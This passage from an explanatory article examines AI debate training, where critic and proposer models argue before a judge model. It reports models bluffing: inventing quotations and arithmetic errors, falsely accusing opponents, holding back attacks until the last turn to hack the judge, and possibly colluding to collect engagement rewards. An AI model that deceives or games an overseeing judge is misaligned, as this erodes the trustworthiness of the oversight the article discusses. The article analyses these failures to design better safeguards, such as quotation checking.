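Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve most problems itself, so it had to rely on the debate and was easily swayed. Critics responded mainly by bluffing. They regularly invented direct quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and put their claims in bold or capital letters. Nearly all their valid criticisms were about copying mistakes.

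Both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy held up best with a critique and a rebuttal from the proposer, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as in debates that had the standard judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals did not help the standard judge in early tests. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to its verdicts already staying reliable with only a critique.

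The rebuttals were not especially good replies, and proposers began to use capitals and accuse the critic of misconduct. In one sample, the critic named no error and only asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative. The proposer replied that the critic had misrepresented its argument, then explained why the derivative was correct. The judge reached the right verdict. Only the explanation was relevant to whether the solution was correct, but a developer looking at the reward alone could not tell whether the explanation or the accusation had won the votes.

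When the researchers told critics to mislead the weakened judge, the critics invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted these claims. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with ordinary critics.

In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they would deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie. Accepting this is reasonable if the only aim is to train a better problem solver, but a person who reads the debate to decide whether to trust an answer needs honest quotations. The same model also plays both proposer and critic, so rewarding it for inventing quotations in one role might make it less honest in the other. The experiment measured only whether its final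 answers were right.

### Checking quotations against the original

Most measures of engagement would miss an invented quotation. Suppose that in the dispute over the letter dated 1862, debater B invents a quotation from debater A and writes, "My opponent admits that 'this paper could date from any decade', so the paper proves nothing."

| Measure | Likely result for B's reply |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Full marks, because it takes up a specific point |
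| Uptake | High, because it uses A's vocabulary |
| Rebuttal precision | High, because it names an argument, locates an error and explains why the error matters |
| Swapping A's speech for another | Could pass, if B invents a different quotation for each speech |
| Searching A's speech for the quoted words | Fails |

A program can easily check whether each quotation attributed to the opponent appears in the opponent's earlier turns, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation, and mark the result before the judge reads the debate. Research on debates about short stories already checks quotations from the story in this way. Arnesen and colleagues marked verified quotations in their transcripts, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes debaters who support their arguments with "certified quotes". Kenton and colleagues penalised critics for exceeding the word limit but not for misquoting.

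The check would miss a debater who quotes real words but cuts the condition attached to them, such as "if the steel is grade A". If invented quotations lost votes, training might also teach debaters to use false paraphrases instead. One could require debaters to include the exact passage with each paraphrase and have an LLM coder compare the two. To catch a false claim that the opponent misread the problem, one would have to compare the solution with the original question.

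### Word limits and critics that took over

In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and critics won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer text. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. So Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess, but they did not limit the critic's private reasoning.

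Accuracy was similar under all three word limits, although critics were more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated the debate. The researchers believe debate training with current models and rules will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

The limit also restricts honest criticism. The correct objection about the missing roots fitted within 100 words because it concerned a single assumption. A flaw that appears only when the reader compares several steps may need a longer explanation, and a critic without room for that explanation has a reason to choose a simpler point. A low engagement score under a tight limit may therefore be due to the limit rather than the debater.

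Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the critics did win by fooling the judge. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critics learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it only in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. A simple count of replies would not show that the critic had delayed its attack.

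The proposer still became more accurate. This can happen because training depends on which solutions do better than others. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are right, fewer than half of the judge's verdicts are correct, but it is still four times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini experiment used harder problems and more capable models, so both roles had something to learn besides persuasion.

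This is plausible, but the word limit may matter at least as much, since critics also came to dominate in the Gemini experiment when there was no limit. The strength of the judge probably matters too. When Wells and colleagues used the Qwen model itself as judge, it also rejected more correct solutions as training went on, but the change was slower and less extreme. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the main Gemini experiment. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

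### Rewarding engagement itself

If rewarding debaters only for winning the verdict teaches them to bluff, a developer might also reward them for engagement. No published study appears to have done this with debaters arguing before a judge for oversight, but researchers have tried similar rewards in other settings.

The most direct case comes from collaborative debate. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, agents stopped discussing each other's reasoning during training and gave only a final answer. To make them refer to each other again, the researchers rewarded expressions such as "I agree", "but I think" and "skeptical". However, an agent can earn this reward by writing "I agree, but I think the answer is 12" without using anything it read.

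*ToMAP* (2025), a method for training persuasive models, penalises repetition because the models tended to repeat their earlier turns. The penalty has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the persuasion reward. The penalty gives a debater a reason to say something new, but not to answer the other side. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) trains a model to answer reviewers' criticisms of academic papers and rewards it partly for the quality of its replies. An earlier version of the same model scores that quality, so if it overrates a certain kind of empty reply, training could reinforce the bias.

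*MAPoRL* (2025) instead rewards agents in collaborative debate for their effect on others' answers. Increasing the reward for persuading others with a correct answer worsened results by 1.32%. Increasing the reward for wrong answers that led others to better ones improved results on a related measure by 17.2%. An agent can't earn this reward with polite phrases alone, because another agent's answer has to improve. However, the reward can only be calculated when the right answers are known, and it would not work for debaters that must keep their assigned sides.

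Even a small reward for justification and counterarguments could favour the wrong replies. Debater A's empty praise of the objection about the letterhead scored 6 out of 6 on the two combined, while the reply that cited the 1859 newspaper scored 3. Suppose a developer divides this score by 6, multiplies it by 0.2 and adds the result to A's share of the judge's votes. The praise then gets a bonus of 0.2 and the newspaper reply gets 0.1, so training favours the newspaper reply only if its share of the votes is more than 10 percentage points higher.

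Paying both debaters for engagement also creates a reason to cooperate. If e(A) and e(B) are their engagement scores and the bonus has weight w, their rewards add up to

1 + w[e(A) + e(B)].

The debaters could raise their total reward by giving each other easy objections to answer and leaving serious weaknesses alone. Giving A a bonus of w[e(A) − e(B)] and B the opposite amount would keep the total at 1, but each debater could then gain by making its argument harder to answer.

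Penalizing debaters for faults that a program can verify, such as misquoting the opponent, would be safer than rewarding them for sounding engaged. Developers could use broader engagement scores only to monitor training, not as part of the reward. They could also include some solutions with known errors and record how often the critic finds the errors. If engagement scores rose but the critic found no more of these errors, the debaters would probably be learning to sound responsive without getting better at refuting each other.
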